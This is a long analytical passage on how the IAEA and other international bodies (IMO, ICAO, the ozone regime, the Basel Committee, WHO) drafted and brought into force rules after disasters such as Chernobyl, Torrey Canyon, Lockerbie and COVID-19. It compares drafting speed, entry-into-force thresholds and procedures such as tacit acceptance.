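The experts saved the most time by keeping the duties few. A party to the notification convention must warn others, supply information and keep a contact point open at all hours, but it does not have to run its reactors more safely. Under the assistance convention, a state asked for help must promptly decide whether it can provide any, but it may refuse. States must also tell the agency which experts and equipment they could make available, within the limits of their capabilities. Neither treaty creates a fund. Indonesia and Sudan wanted one for poorer countries, but the American, Belgian and Brazilian experts welcomed or insisted on the absence of new costs.

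Because of this restraint, the conventions did not cover compensation for victims in other countries, which several governments considered the most important question after Chernobyl. Luxembourg had no reactors, but one of the world's largest nuclear plants stood near its border. Its expert objected that a state could cause an accident, help a neighbour clean up the damage, and then bill the neighbour for the help. Luxembourg joined the consensus but said it was unlikely to sign the assistance convention. Watanabe's list of August 1987 includes Luxembourg under the notification convention but not under the assistance convention.

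Argentina's expert objected that the same treaty protected the helper too much. Under its standard terms, the requesting state deals with claims by third parties and compensates the helper for deaths, injuries and lost equipment, unless an individual has caused the harm by wilful misconduct. The expert thought it unreasonable for a country in the middle of a disaster to take on all these obligations. The terms do favour the helper, but they also addressed the long-standing American concern about lawsuits.

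The negotiators dealt with this disagreement by letting a state that joins the assistance convention declare that it is not bound by the main provisions on immunity or on claims. This brought in governments whose domestic law did not allow such privileges, as Malaysia's expert noted. It also weakened the treaty's original purpose of settling the terms before an emergency. Those who help a country that has opted out must still negotiate protection during the emergency or go without it.

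Both conventions allow a similar exception for disputes. If two states cannot settle a disagreement about the treaty within a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has declared that it does not accept this procedure. France, Indonesia and Peru all signalled that they might use the exception or that they needed it. The exception considerably weakens the notification convention, which contains no inspections or penalties. Once a state has opted out, other governments have no tribunal where they can bring a complaint under the treaty about a late warning.

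The experts also avoided putting a number in the notification trigger. A measured level of radiation would have been far easier to apply than "radiological safety significance", and experts from Austria, Canada, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Switzerland all criticised the threshold as vague. But governments were very unlikely to agree on a number in four weeks, because European limits for radioactive iodine in milk had just differed by a factor of a hundred. In his speech to the special session, Blix listed the levels at which authorities had declared milk unfit to drink: 2,000 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) in Britain and Sweden, 1,000 in Poland, 500 in Hungary, 370 in Austria and 20 in the West German state of Hesse.

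So the drafters probably had to accept the vague phrase to get any worldwide trigger that summer. Sweden's expert suggested that neighbours could write precise levels into bilateral agreements, and Denmark and Sweden were about to sign an agreement on notification and information exchange. Van Gorkom called standard terms and measurements a high priority for the agency. Amending the treaty itself would be slow, however. It requires a conference of the parties and a two-thirds majority of all of them, and an amendment then binds only the states that consent to it. The drafters could have put the threshold in a technical annex that was easier to change, but the convention has no annexes.

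Some defects seem to result from haste alone. Argentina's expert pointed out that the agency must supply detailed information on request to parties, its own members and relevant international organisations. A country that was neither a party nor a member could receive the first alarm through the agency but had no right to the details, even if the radioactive cloud was overhead. He also regretted the loss of an article that would have required affected countries to share their measurements so that the agency could track the release.

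### Adoption and entry into force

Few of the 62 governments that had settled the drafts in August wanted to risk them by asking for another change. In September the Board took note of the drafts without reopening them and passed them to the General Conference with a recommendation. A committee of the whole Conference then negotiated for two days, mainly over the political document that accompanied the treaties. Mexico's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries, said that delegates had regarded the conventions as satisfactory from the outset but that the accompanying document had needed many adjustments. The Conference adopted everything by acclamation on the afternoon of 26 September.

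According to the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1987), the Philippine delegate complained that the pace had kept governments from studying the treaties thoroughly, which he called "unusual and unprecedented in treaty-making practice". Japan's delegate could not sign on the day because his government had not completed its national procedures, but he promised that in the meantime Japan would report any accident with possible cross-border effects.

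The final clauses helped bring the treaties into force after adoption. Each treaty enters into force thirty days after three states consent to it, and a state can consent by signature alone. On 25 September, Norway's delegate announced that both treaties would bind her country from signature, and Denmark's said that his government would sign the notification convention without needing to ratify it. The drafters could therefore count on two of the three consents for that convention before it was adopted. Danish law did require ratification of the assistance convention, which touches on more domestic matters. The assistance convention entered into force 153 days after adoption, the same length of time as from the accident to adoption.

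Argentina's expert called the low number of parties required "a worrying indication" of the interests behind the convention, and the Philippine delegate thought a higher number would have better represented the agency's 113 members. Their concern is understandable, but the harm is hard to see, because three early parties could impose nothing on the others. The benefit was also modest, since a warning system with three parties covers few reactors. But the rule let each later government join a system already in operation, without waiting for dozens of parliaments to approve it.

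A state can also apply either convention provisionally before it is formally bound. West Germany said it would do this, and Austria and Denmark promised to respect the treaties before they entered into force. The Philippine delegate worried about states having only provisional rights and obligations, and provisional application leaves some uncertainty about what one government can demand from another. That uncertainty seems acceptable for a duty to send a warning, but it would be harder to accept for liability or the immunity of foreign staff.

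### What became of the two treaties

Many governments joined the conventions. Blix told the General Assembly in the autumn that some 60 states had already signed. Watanabe lists 68 states for the notification convention and 66 for the assistance convention as of August 1987, without separating those that had signed from those that had ratified. The United States, the Soviet Union, China, Britain and France are on both lists, and Argentina is on neither. *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, an undated page by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, lists 136 parties to the notification convention, including four international organisations.

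The agency built a permanent system on these texts. The IAEA's *Nuclear safety conventions* describes the two treaties as the basis of the international framework for emergency preparedness and response. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, members improved the practical arrangements for carrying them out, according to the IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety*. They did not need new treaties to do this, because the original texts left most operational detail to the agency and its members. The conventions also had some influence outside the nuclear field. By 1987 the UN Environment Programme had proposed similar ones for chemical accidents.

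Membership and daily use are weaker evidence of whether the treaty solves the problem that Chernobyl exposed, which was a government's silence in the first days. A cooperative state now has a contact list, a standard set of facts to send and an office in Vienna that will forward them, but a state that wants to conceal an accident can still claim that it expected no significant effects abroad. That would mean breaking or stretching a legal duty, which may deter some officials, but the treaty gives other states no way to check the claim at the time.

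The subjects that the experts left out took much longer. The IAEA's *International legal instruments corroborate liability safety regimes* lists a 1988 protocol that linked the two existing systems of nuclear liability, and two further liability agreements in 1997. States adopted a general convention on nuclear safety in 1994. The IAEA had helped states agree on warnings and assistance in one summer, but they took eleven years to agree on who pays for the damage, even though the agency was available throughout with much the same staff, membership and rules.

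## How maritime, aviation, ozone and financial bodies made rules after disasters

After Chernobyl, the IAEA's members wrote new treaties. A standing body can also amend an existing treaty, add a protocol (a further treaty attached to an earlier one), or publish a standard that national regulators put into force. Bodies responsible for shipping, aviation, the environment and banking have between them used all of these routes after a shock. In the cases below, none acted as quickly as the IAEA, which took five months from accident to adoption. The wait before the rules took effect varied even more, from about sixteen months to more than fourteen years.

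| Event | Rules that followed | Adopted | In force | Months from event to adoption | Months from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torrey Canyon oil spill, 18 March 1967 | Convention on intervention on the high seas | 29 November 1969 | 6 May 1975 | 32 | 65 |
| Torrey Canyon oil spill, 18 March 1967 | Convention on civil liability for oil pollution | 29 November 1969 | 19 June 1975 | 32 | 67 |
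| Shooting down of Korean Air Lines 007, 1 September 1983 | Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention | 10 May 1984 | 1 October 1998 | 8 | 173 |
| First report of the ozone hole, 16 May 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 28 | 16 |
| Achille Lauro hijacking, 7 October 1985 | Convention on maritime violence | 10 March 1988 | 1 March 1992 | 29 | 48 |
| Lockerbie bombing, 21 December 1988 | Convention on marking plastic explosives | 1 March 1991 | 21 June 1998 | 26 | 88 |
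| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Ship security code | 12 December 2002 | 1 July 2004 | 15 | 19 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Protocol to the convention on maritime violence | 14 October 2005 | 28 July 2010 | 49 | 57 |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | Basel III banking standards (not a treaty) | 16 December 2010 | Phased in from 1 January 2013 | 27 | 25 |

States adopted Article 3 bis faster than the other rules, but it took the longest to enter into force. Drafting speed is therefore a poor guide to when a rule will apply. The legal route used for each rule explains a good part of the difference in how long they took to enter into force.

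### Two conventions after an oil spill

On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran onto a reef between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End, in south-west England, with 119,328 tons of crude oil on board, according to i-law's *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. The ship flew the Liberian flag and lay outside British territorial waters, so it was unclear what Britain could lawfully do to the wreck, which its air force eventually bombed, and who had to pay for the damage.

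The responsible body was the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), the United Nations agency for shipping, which became the International Maritime Organization (IMO) in 1982. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1967), the record of the British Parliament, shows that Britain called for an extraordinary meeting of IMCO's Council on 4 and 5 May, less than seven weeks after the accident. But IMCO had no standing legal committee and had to create one that year, according to IMO's *Legal Committee*. Creating it after the disaster probably caused some delay.

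IMCO's *Convening of a Conference on "Torrey Canyon" Matters* (1968) came twenty months after the spill and called governments to a conference in Brussels in November 1969. The conference would consider two sets of draft articles, one on public law, covering what a coastal state may do to a foreign ship, and one on private law, covering who pays. IMCO's Assembly told the Secretary-General to send both drafts to governments, the public-law articles first, and made the drafts and the governments' comments the conference's working documents. It also invited all members of the United Nations and its agencies, so states outside IMCO could take part.

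The Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, prepared its own draft on liability, and the delegates in Brussels took sections from both that draft and IMCO's. A professional association can be a useful source of drafts when a secretariat is small, although its members may favour the industry they serve.

The first convention allows a coastal state to act against a ship on the high seas when an accident threatens its coast with oil. According to IMO's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, the state must consult the flag state and do no more than necessary, and it owes compensation if it goes further. The convention excludes warships, so its drafters avoided the kind of dispute over military accidents that nearly blocked agreement in Vienna in 1986. The second convention makes a tanker's owner liable up to a limit, without proof of fault,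 and requires insurance for larger cargoes.

Both conventions then took more than five years to enter into force. The first needed the consent of fifteen states, and the second needed eight, including five with large tanker fleets. A threshold of three states, as in the Chernobyl treaties, would have brought them into force sooner, but a liability scheme without the main tanker fleets would have covered few ships. The intervention convention also covered only oil. Governments adopted a protocol in 1973 to extend it to other dangerous substances, but the protocol took another ten years to enter into force.

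### A convention on violence at sea

In October 1985 armed Palestinians seized the Italian cruise ship Achille Lauro off Egypt and killed a passenger. IMO had little experience of terrorism, but its Assembly was due to meet the following month. According to IMO's *SUA Treaties*, the Assembly supported an American proposal to develop preventive measures and adopted a resolution on the subject. In 1986 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, where governments work out technical rules, issued a circular on protecting passengers and crews, which was advisory, as was the resolution.

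Austria, Egypt and Italy made the first formal proposal for a convention in November 1986, and the work took sixteen months from then. Representatives of seventy-six states opened a conference in Rome on 1 March 1988 and adopted the text nine days later. Its central provision requires states to either extradite or prosecute anyone suspected of seizing or attacking a ship.

The drafters could adapt that duty from two aviation treaties, the 1970 convention on hijacking and the 1971 convention on sabotage of aircraft. A technical institution that lacks material of its own can therefore borrow from a neighbouring field if the legal problem is similar. The match was close here because a hijacker who reaches another country raises much the same question whether he arrives by air or by sea.

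### Tacit acceptance

For years, governments adopted amendments to shipping treaties but could not bring them into force. Under the older conventions, an amendment took effect only after a fixed share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. As more states joined a convention, an amendment came to need more acceptances than the convention itself had needed to take effect. According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances.

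In 1974 governments replaced the whole convention. The new one included tacit acceptance, a procedure that makes an amendment binding on members on a set date unless enough of them object. IMO reports that such amendments generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

The procedure proved useful after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when governments feared that terrorists would use ships or ports next. IMO's Assembly ordered a review of its security rules on 20 November 2001, ten weeks later. The Maritime Safety Committee and a working group that met between its sessions then prepared new rules, according to Marine Link's *IMO Adopts Comprehensive Maritime Security Measures* (2002). They could build on existing texts. IMO's *Conference resolution 1 and related amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2002) lists the relevant ones, including the resolution and circular that followed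 the Achille Lauro hijacking and a later circular on ferry security.

The resolution also sets out how the amendments would become law:

1. IMO circulated the proposed amendments to all its members and to all parties to SOLAS.
2. The parties met in London from 9 to 13 December 2002. They adopted the amendments on 12 December, for which SOLAS requires two-thirds of the parties present and voting.
3. The conference chose 1 January 2004 as the date on which the amendments would count as accepted. The normal period under SOLAS is two years, and the minimum is one year.
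4. Until that date, any party could object. Objections from more than one-third of the parties would have blocked the amendments, and so would objections from parties whose merchant fleets together made up at least half of the world's tonnage.
5. Objections reached neither threshold, so the amendments entered into force six months later, on 1 July 2004. Under SOLAS, an amendment of this kind does not bind a party that has objected to it.

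The tonnage threshold protects the countries where most ships are registered. Without it, many states with few ships could impose costs that fall mostly on a few registries. The procedure thus keeps a collective veto for the states whose cooperation matters most, but they have to use it openly and before a deadline.

Under tacit acceptance, a government that does nothing accepts the amendment, instead of staying outside it as it would under ratification. A slow parliament could therefore no longer delay the date the amendments took effect for other countries, though national review could still take place. The Australian government, for example, presented the amendments to its Parliament as a proposed binding treaty action.

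It is debatable whether silence amounts to real consent, particularly when a small ministry may not have read the amendment. Abashidze, in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*, attributes the procedure of treating silence as consent to the changing needs of maritime governance. Its defenders can also point out that every party accepted the procedure when it joined SOLAS.

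The new rules cover passenger ships, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, and mobile drilling units on international voyages, as well as the ports that serve them. Warships are again exempt. Governments set security levels, and ships must carry certificates showing that they comply. The details are in the separate International Ship and Port Facility Security Code. Its first part is mandatory, and its second part contains recommendations. Changes to the mandatory part go through the SOLAS amendment procedure, while the Maritime Safety Committee can change the recommendations under its own rules. The code can therefore include practical advice alongside binding rules without requiring governments to accept the advice as law.

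The conference also moved up an existing deadline. SOLAS already required ships to carry equipment that automatically broadcasts their identity and position, and many cargo ships now had to install it by the end of 2004. After a crisis, moving up an agreed date may be the easiest change to negotiate because delegates have already accepted the requirement.

In SOLAS, however, tacit acceptance applies to most of the technical annex but not to the convention's articles. States also use it mainly for matters that their transport ministries can carry out. The review that IMO's Assembly ordered in November 2001 extended to its Legal Committee, and one result was the 2005 protocol to the convention on maritime violence. That protocol makes it a crime to use a ship as a weapon or to transport certain weapons and materials. It also sets out when one state may board another state's ships. The flag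 state must authorise the boarding, but it may declare in advance that other parties can board if it does not reply within four hours.

States had to ratify this protocol in the ordinary way, and it took 57 months to enter into force, compared with 19 for the security code. The organisation and the threat were the same, so the procedure probably accounts for much of the gap. The subject also accounts for some of it, because new crimes and the boarding of ships involve powers that governments guard closely, and few would let a rule on such matters bind them by default.

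### Two aviation treaties and the cost of ratification

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, called an extraordinary session of its Assembly. On 10 May 1984 the Assembly adopted an amendment adding Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation.

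Under the new article, states "recognize" that they must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The article also confirms that a state may order an aircraft to land if it crosses the state's territory without permission. The amendment is about a page long, which helps explain why negotiators could finish it in eight months.

Ratification was slow. The Chicago Convention requires at least two-thirds of ICAO's members to ratify an amendment, which meant 102 states. ICAO's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* lists the date of every ratification. South Korea ratified in February 1985 and 50 states had done so by the end of 1988, but the next 52 took almost ten years. The Soviet Union ratified in August 1990, Germany in 1996, and China in 1997. Guinea was the 102nd, on 1 October 1998. The list now has 164 parties, not including the United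 States.

The delay may have done less harm than these figures suggest, because the word "recognize" implies that the ban on shooting at airliners already existed. Governments and lawyers could therefore treat the ban as binding on everyone before the amendment entered into force. A treaty that creates a new office, fund or reporting channel lacks that advantage, because none of these can operate until the states have consented.

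ICAO has a faster procedure for technical rules. Its Council, made up of elected member states, can adopt changes to the annexes of the Chicago Convention by a two-thirds vote. The changes take effect unless a majority of ICAO's members disapprove, and a state that cannot comply can notify ICAO that its own rules differ. But a statement about when a state may use force does not belong in a technical annex, so the Assembly amended the convention itself.

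ICAO's next major treaty combined both procedures. In December 1988 a bomb made with plastic explosive, which was hard for airport equipment to detect, destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The ICAO Council responded with a resolution directed at member states, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (2010). A conference in Montreal then adopted a convention on 1 March 1991.

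The convention requires manufacturers to mix one of four detectable chemicals into the explosive and requires states to ban unmarked material. According to ICAO's *Administrative Package for Ratification of or Accession to the Convention*, a commission of 15 to 19 explosives experts follows the technology and proposes changes to the list of chemicals. The Council sends these proposals to the parties. Unless five parties object within 90 days, a change enters into force 180 days later for every party that has not objected.

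The experts used this procedure twice in the convention's first eight years. They removed one of the four chemicals in 2002, and in 2005 they raised the minimum concentration of another from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Without a technical annex, either change could have required a new round of ratifications.

The convention took much longer to enter into force than its list later took to amend. It needed 35 states to join, including at least five that produced plastic explosives, and did not take effect until June 1998. Requiring producer states made sense, since a marking rule would achieve little without the manufacturers, but it gave those states control over the starting date. The drafters had created a fast process for technical updates, but states could not use it for the seven years before the convention took effect.

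### Ozone: a framework first, then a protocol

The ozone treaties followed a different pattern because governments had begun negotiating before the shock. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began organising treaty talks in the early 1980s, but by 1985 governments still could not agree on limits for CFCs. The United States and several allies favoured restrictions on uses such as spray cans, while the European Community preferred a ceiling on production capacity.

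They therefore adopted what they could agree on. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, of 22 March 1985, commits its parties to cooperate on research and exchange information, but it does not limit any chemical. The same conference asked UNEP to continue work on a protocol about CFCs and to hold another conference, if possible in 1987.

Eight weeks later, British scientists reported in *Nature* that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. This ozone hole alarmed a public that had lost interest in the subject. UNEP already had a mandate, a target date and experienced negotiators. Formal talks on the protocol opened in December 1986 and ended in Montreal on 16 September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole.

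A framework treaty with later protocols divides the work among three levels:

- The framework convention contains the general aims, the institutions and the procedure for adopting protocols. A government can join it at little cost.
- A protocol contains the specific duties. The Montreal Protocol first required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then to cut it by 20 per cent from 1993 and by half from 1998.
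- Within the protocol, the parties can tighten the limits on listed chemicals through decisions called adjustments. A qualified majority is enough if they cannot reach consensus, and the result binds every party without ratification. To add a new chemical, they have to adopt an amendment and ratify it, as they did with the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

Governments could therefore begin with modest cuts and strengthen them as evidence accumulated. The protocol was to enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states representing two-thirds of 1986 world consumption had joined by then. Enough states joined in time. This condition resembled the rule on producers in the explosives convention, yet the protocol took 16 months to enter into force and the convention took 88. The fixed date may have helped. Restrictions on trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol also helped, because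 they made it expensive to wait.

This design also lets a government that wants to avoid costly duties sign a framework, claim that it has acted, and then resist every protocol. The Vienna Convention would have done little for the ozone layer if the talks had stopped in 1985. It became useful two years later because governments had decided to continue the talks and set a date.

Substitutes for CFCs also made agreement easier. Chemical companies had fought regulation for a decade, but in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, announced its support for international limits. A company that could make substitutes could gain from a rule that forced customers to buy them, particularly if the rule also applied to its foreign competitors.

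Substitutes for the main uses, however, still needed development. DuPont had cut back its research around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and in 1986 it still expected to need about five years to bring replacements to market. Companies needed the prospect of a treaty before they would invest, and governments needed reasonable confidence that the substitutes would come. The protocol's gradual timetable met both needs because the deeper cuts came late enough for manufacturers to develop and test new chemicals. Negotiators may therefore need only a plausible technical solution, as long as the first obligations do not depend on it.

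### Banking standards without a treaty

The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules without a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the crisis with producing the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III banking standards. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created the board in April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They built it from an existing forum of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The board monitors risks to the financial system and coordinates the work of other bodies, but its charter creates no legal rights or obligations.

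The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors have met since 1974, published Basel III in December 2010. One central rule raised the minimum for common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses first, from 2 per cent of risk-weighted assets to 4.5 per cent. Basel III also added a buffer of 2.5 per cent, with a transition until 2019.

The committee's decisions have no legal force. A standard becomes binding only when each member turns it into domestic law or regulation, and the committee then checks how faithfully members have done so. Governments follow the standards largely out of self-interest. Investors and foreign regulators tend to distrust banks from countries with weaker rules, and supervisors in the major financial centres can make it harder for them to operate. Even so, the European Union and the United States both began to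 apply the main capital rules in January 2014, a year after the agreed date.

Standards of this kind are easier to agree on because few countries negotiate them. When the crisis began, the Basel Committee had members from 13 countries, all of them rich. Poorer countries had no vote on rules that affected the foreign banks operating in their territory and often shaped their own regulations. In 2009 the committee more than doubled its membership, adding China, India and Brazil, among others. The crisis had made the old membership hard to defend, since the G20 now expected large emerging economies to share in the response.

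Most countries remained outside the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, and South Africa is still the only African member of either. The board consults other countries through regional groups, but they do not take part in its decisions. Many of them adopt parts of Basel III anyway to reassure investors, and then have to apply rules designed for large international banks to small domestic ones. A treaty conference open to all states would have given them a say in the rules, although it would almost certainly have taken longer.

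### Choosing a legal instrument

An amendment by tacit acceptance is usually the best choice if a widely ratified treaty already covers the activity and the new rule is technical. It gives the rule legal force on a known date, and the parties have already accepted the procedure. But the treaty must already contain that procedure, because drafters cannot add it in the middle of a crisis. An amendment that two-thirds of the parties must ratify is a poor choice when time matters. It makes sense mainly for a principle, such as the ban in Article 3 bis, that has some effect as a public commitment before it enters into force.

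States need a new treaty when they must accept duties that no existing agreement covers, or give one another powers over their citizens, ships or companies. Its drafters must mainly decide how many states, and which ones, have to join before it takes effect. A low number suits a duty that is useful even among a few parties, such as sending warnings. If the rule would fail without the states that have the main producers or operators, the treaty must not take effect until they join, and the drafters should give them a reason to join quickly.

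A framework with protocols suits a problem that governments accept as real but whose size or cost of dealing with it they still dispute. It works best if they adopt the framework before a crisis, together with a mandate and a date for the first protocol. If they adopt it afterwards, they may spend the period of greatest public attention negotiating an agreement that requires very little.

A standard is the most practical route when a few jurisdictions control most of the activity and their regulators can already impose rules. It can also change often without a diplomatic conference. But other governments have no legal claim against a country that ignores it, and the countries left out may have little reason to consider it fair.

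A body can also use these routes one after another. IMO recommended security measures in the month after the Achille Lauro hijacking, adopted a convention on prosecution in 1988, and drew on the early recommendations when it wrote mandatory rules in 2002. This way, a body can issue advice soon after a disaster and leave the parts that need parliaments' consent to a later conference.

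## When an institution is not enough, and when it is not needed

The IAEA's availability to draft for governments is the usual explanation for why they agreed within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, but it was probably not the main reason. If it were, a serious accident in a field with a capable body should usually lead to a treaty soon afterwards, and governments without such a body should need years. Yet after the Fukushima accident in 2011, the IAEA produced only a voluntary plan, and in 1996 and 1997 governments wrote and signed a treaty banning landmines in about fourteen months with no organisation to host them.

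### Fukushima and the voluntary plan

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down and more than 160,000 people had to flee, according to The Japan Times (2015). The prospects for new rules looked good. Ten days after the earthquake, the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, told the agency's Board that the emergency arrangements made after Chernobyl needed reassessment, and the parties to the main treaty on reactor safety were already due to meet in Vienna in April. Diplomatic Courier, an international affairs magazine, called the early momentum strong and predicted that it would build.

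The agency's safety standards were voluntary, and so were its peer reviews, in which foreign specialists assess a plant or a regulator. Reformers wanted to make both compulsory. According to *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015), Russia and Switzerland proposed this right after the accident and the agency put forward similar ideas, but China, India and the United States rejected them as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

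The agency softened its action plan from draft to draft that summer, as Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) describes:

- It dropped a target of reviewing 10 per cent of the world's roughly 440 reactors within three years, along with a suggestion that it could choose them at random.
- In the second draft, states would "commit to periodically invite peer reviews". The third draft, dated 29 August, only "strongly encouraged" them to host reviews "voluntarily".
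- It deleted a sentence that had called robust implementation of the plan a significant step forward.

A Western diplomat told Reuters that people were becoming less willing to act together as thoughts of Fukushima faded. All 35 members of the Board voted to approve the plan on 13 September. *'Too weak'* (Kimball, 2011) reports that they included Germany, whose envoy had said the day before that the draft fell short of his government's expectations. The General Conference endorsed the plan on 22 September (IAEA, 2011). Energy Daily reported that diplomats mainly blamed American pressure for weakening the plan, and Switzerland called it a considerable step backwards from what many members had wanted in June.

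The agency's members would not accept a binding text on this subject, although the agency worked almost as quickly as it had after Chernobyl. The plan reached the General Conference 195 days after the Fukushima accident, compared with 153 days for the two treaties of 1986, and the secretariat went through three drafts in a few weeks.

### Who opposed a binding rule on reactor safety

States did not adopt the main treaty on reactor safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. The treaty commits them to a high level of safety but sets no technical benchmarks. Every three years they report on their own safety arrangements and criticise one another's reports.

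Japan's case shows how little force this has. At the 2008 meeting other parties criticised Japan over falsified inspection data and urged it to review how well its reactors would withstand earthquakes, according to documents described in Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response*. Two years later Japan reported that it had implemented the convention, and nobody had the power to make it do more.

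In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required designers and builders of nuclear plants to aim at preventing accidents and at avoiding any release that contaminates land for a long time (text reproduced in the IAEA's *Summary Report*, 2015). It added that these objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants", and most of the opposition was to that clause. A company planning a new reactor can include extra protection in the design, but the owner of a forty-year-old reactor may have to rebuild part of it or shut it down.

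The United States had about a hundred reactors, many of them old. According to Bloomberg, Électricité de France was spending about $13 billion on extra safety features for 59 reactors, or roughly $220 million per reactor, including reinforced bunkers for backup power. American utilities planned to spend about $3 billion, or roughly $30 million per reactor, mostly on portable equipment. American plants were also losing business to cheap natural gas, and American officials worried that a stricter European rule would make their country look careless.

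Russia, the largest exporter of reactors, joined the United States in opposing the amendment, even though their relations were at their worst since the Cold War because of Ukraine. China and India, which had rejected compulsory reviews in 2011, gave the Swiss proposal some support. They were mostly building new reactors, for which the upgrades cost less. According to Hibbs, each reactor vendor also feared a definition of compliance that favoured its competitors, because one American model keeps molten fuel inside the reactor vessel in a severe accident, whereas French and Russian models catch it outside.

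The amendment's supporters won a procedural vote in April 2014, when two-thirds of the parties present and voting agreed to call a diplomatic conference. American officials complained that the Europeans had ambushed them. A working group under Argentina's ambassador, Rafael Grossi, then met eight times and favoured proceeding by consensus, although Hibbs notes that a two-thirds majority could have adopted an amendment. Three-quarters of the parties would then have had to ratify it. Opponents argued that it would get stuck in parliaments, according to The Japan Times. Their concern was reasonable, because a 2005 amendment to the convention on the physical protection of nuclear material was still not in force ten years later.

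Grossi's group had an alternative text ready when the conference opened on 9 February 2015, and that day the parties adopted it as the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. For existing plants, the declaration asks for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable", and its principles guide the parties only "as appropriate". It did require the parties to cover these principles in their later national reports. Grossi defended the compromise by arguing that a split between two sets of rules would be a clear loss. That is a reasonable worry about a treaty amendment, since the countries with the most old reactors could have refused to ratify it. But Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, Hans Wanner, said that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved", according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*.

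### The World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) has stronger formal powers to make law than the IAEA. Its members can adopt regulations on the spread of disease, which bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, a form of tacit acceptance. They can also adopt conventions, which need ratification.

In 1995 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) ordered a revision of the International Health Regulations, which by then required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The revision was still unfinished when SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, spread from southern China in late 2002. WHO issued a global alert in March 2003, and its members adopted the new regulations twenty-six months later, in May 2005. SARS gave governments a reason to finish the revision, and the drafters could use material from the earlier work.

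The notification trigger in the new regulations is better than the one in the Chernobyl convention, which relies on a vague threshold. Officials answer four questions: is the event serious, is it unusual or unexpected, could it spread to other countries, and could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If any two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO may also follow up reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, which makes it harder for a government to conceal an outbreak by staying silent. The duty to notify is demanding by the standards of 1986, and two years of work on it seems fairly quick.

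COVID-19 was a far larger shock, but the treaty response was much slower. WHO declared an international emergency in January 2020, but its members did not agree to negotiate a treaty until December 2021. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began.

In mid-November 2026 governments still could not sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement. The members had put off its most contentious part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Countries in the PABS system would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would receive some of the vaccines, tests and treatments developed from them. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to a WHO release carried in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

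The dispute is over what users of pathogen material must agree to, and when. Developing countries want companies to sign enforceable contracts before they use the material. *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* (Hindustan Times) explains that developed countries want to let users obtain genetic sequences anonymously, which would make it very hard to claim a share of the resulting products. By July 2026 the Africa Group and the European Union had each proposed a model of the whole system. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that both models include binding contracts but differ on where samples and data should be held and when the duty to share benefits begins.

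In May 2026 the members gave the negotiators another year. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that the ninth negotiating meeting ended on 13 November without a finished text and that three more are due between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that the target is now the World Health Assembly of May 2027. Once the annex is complete, the agreement will need sixty ratifications to enter into force.

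The negotiators of 1986 left out compensation for victims abroad, and their treaties entered into force without it. The health negotiators postponed their hardest question, but countries cannot sign the agreement until it is answered. This condition protects developing countries, which might otherwise have joined a treaty that required them to share pathogens and never received anything in return, but it also delays every other part of the agreement.

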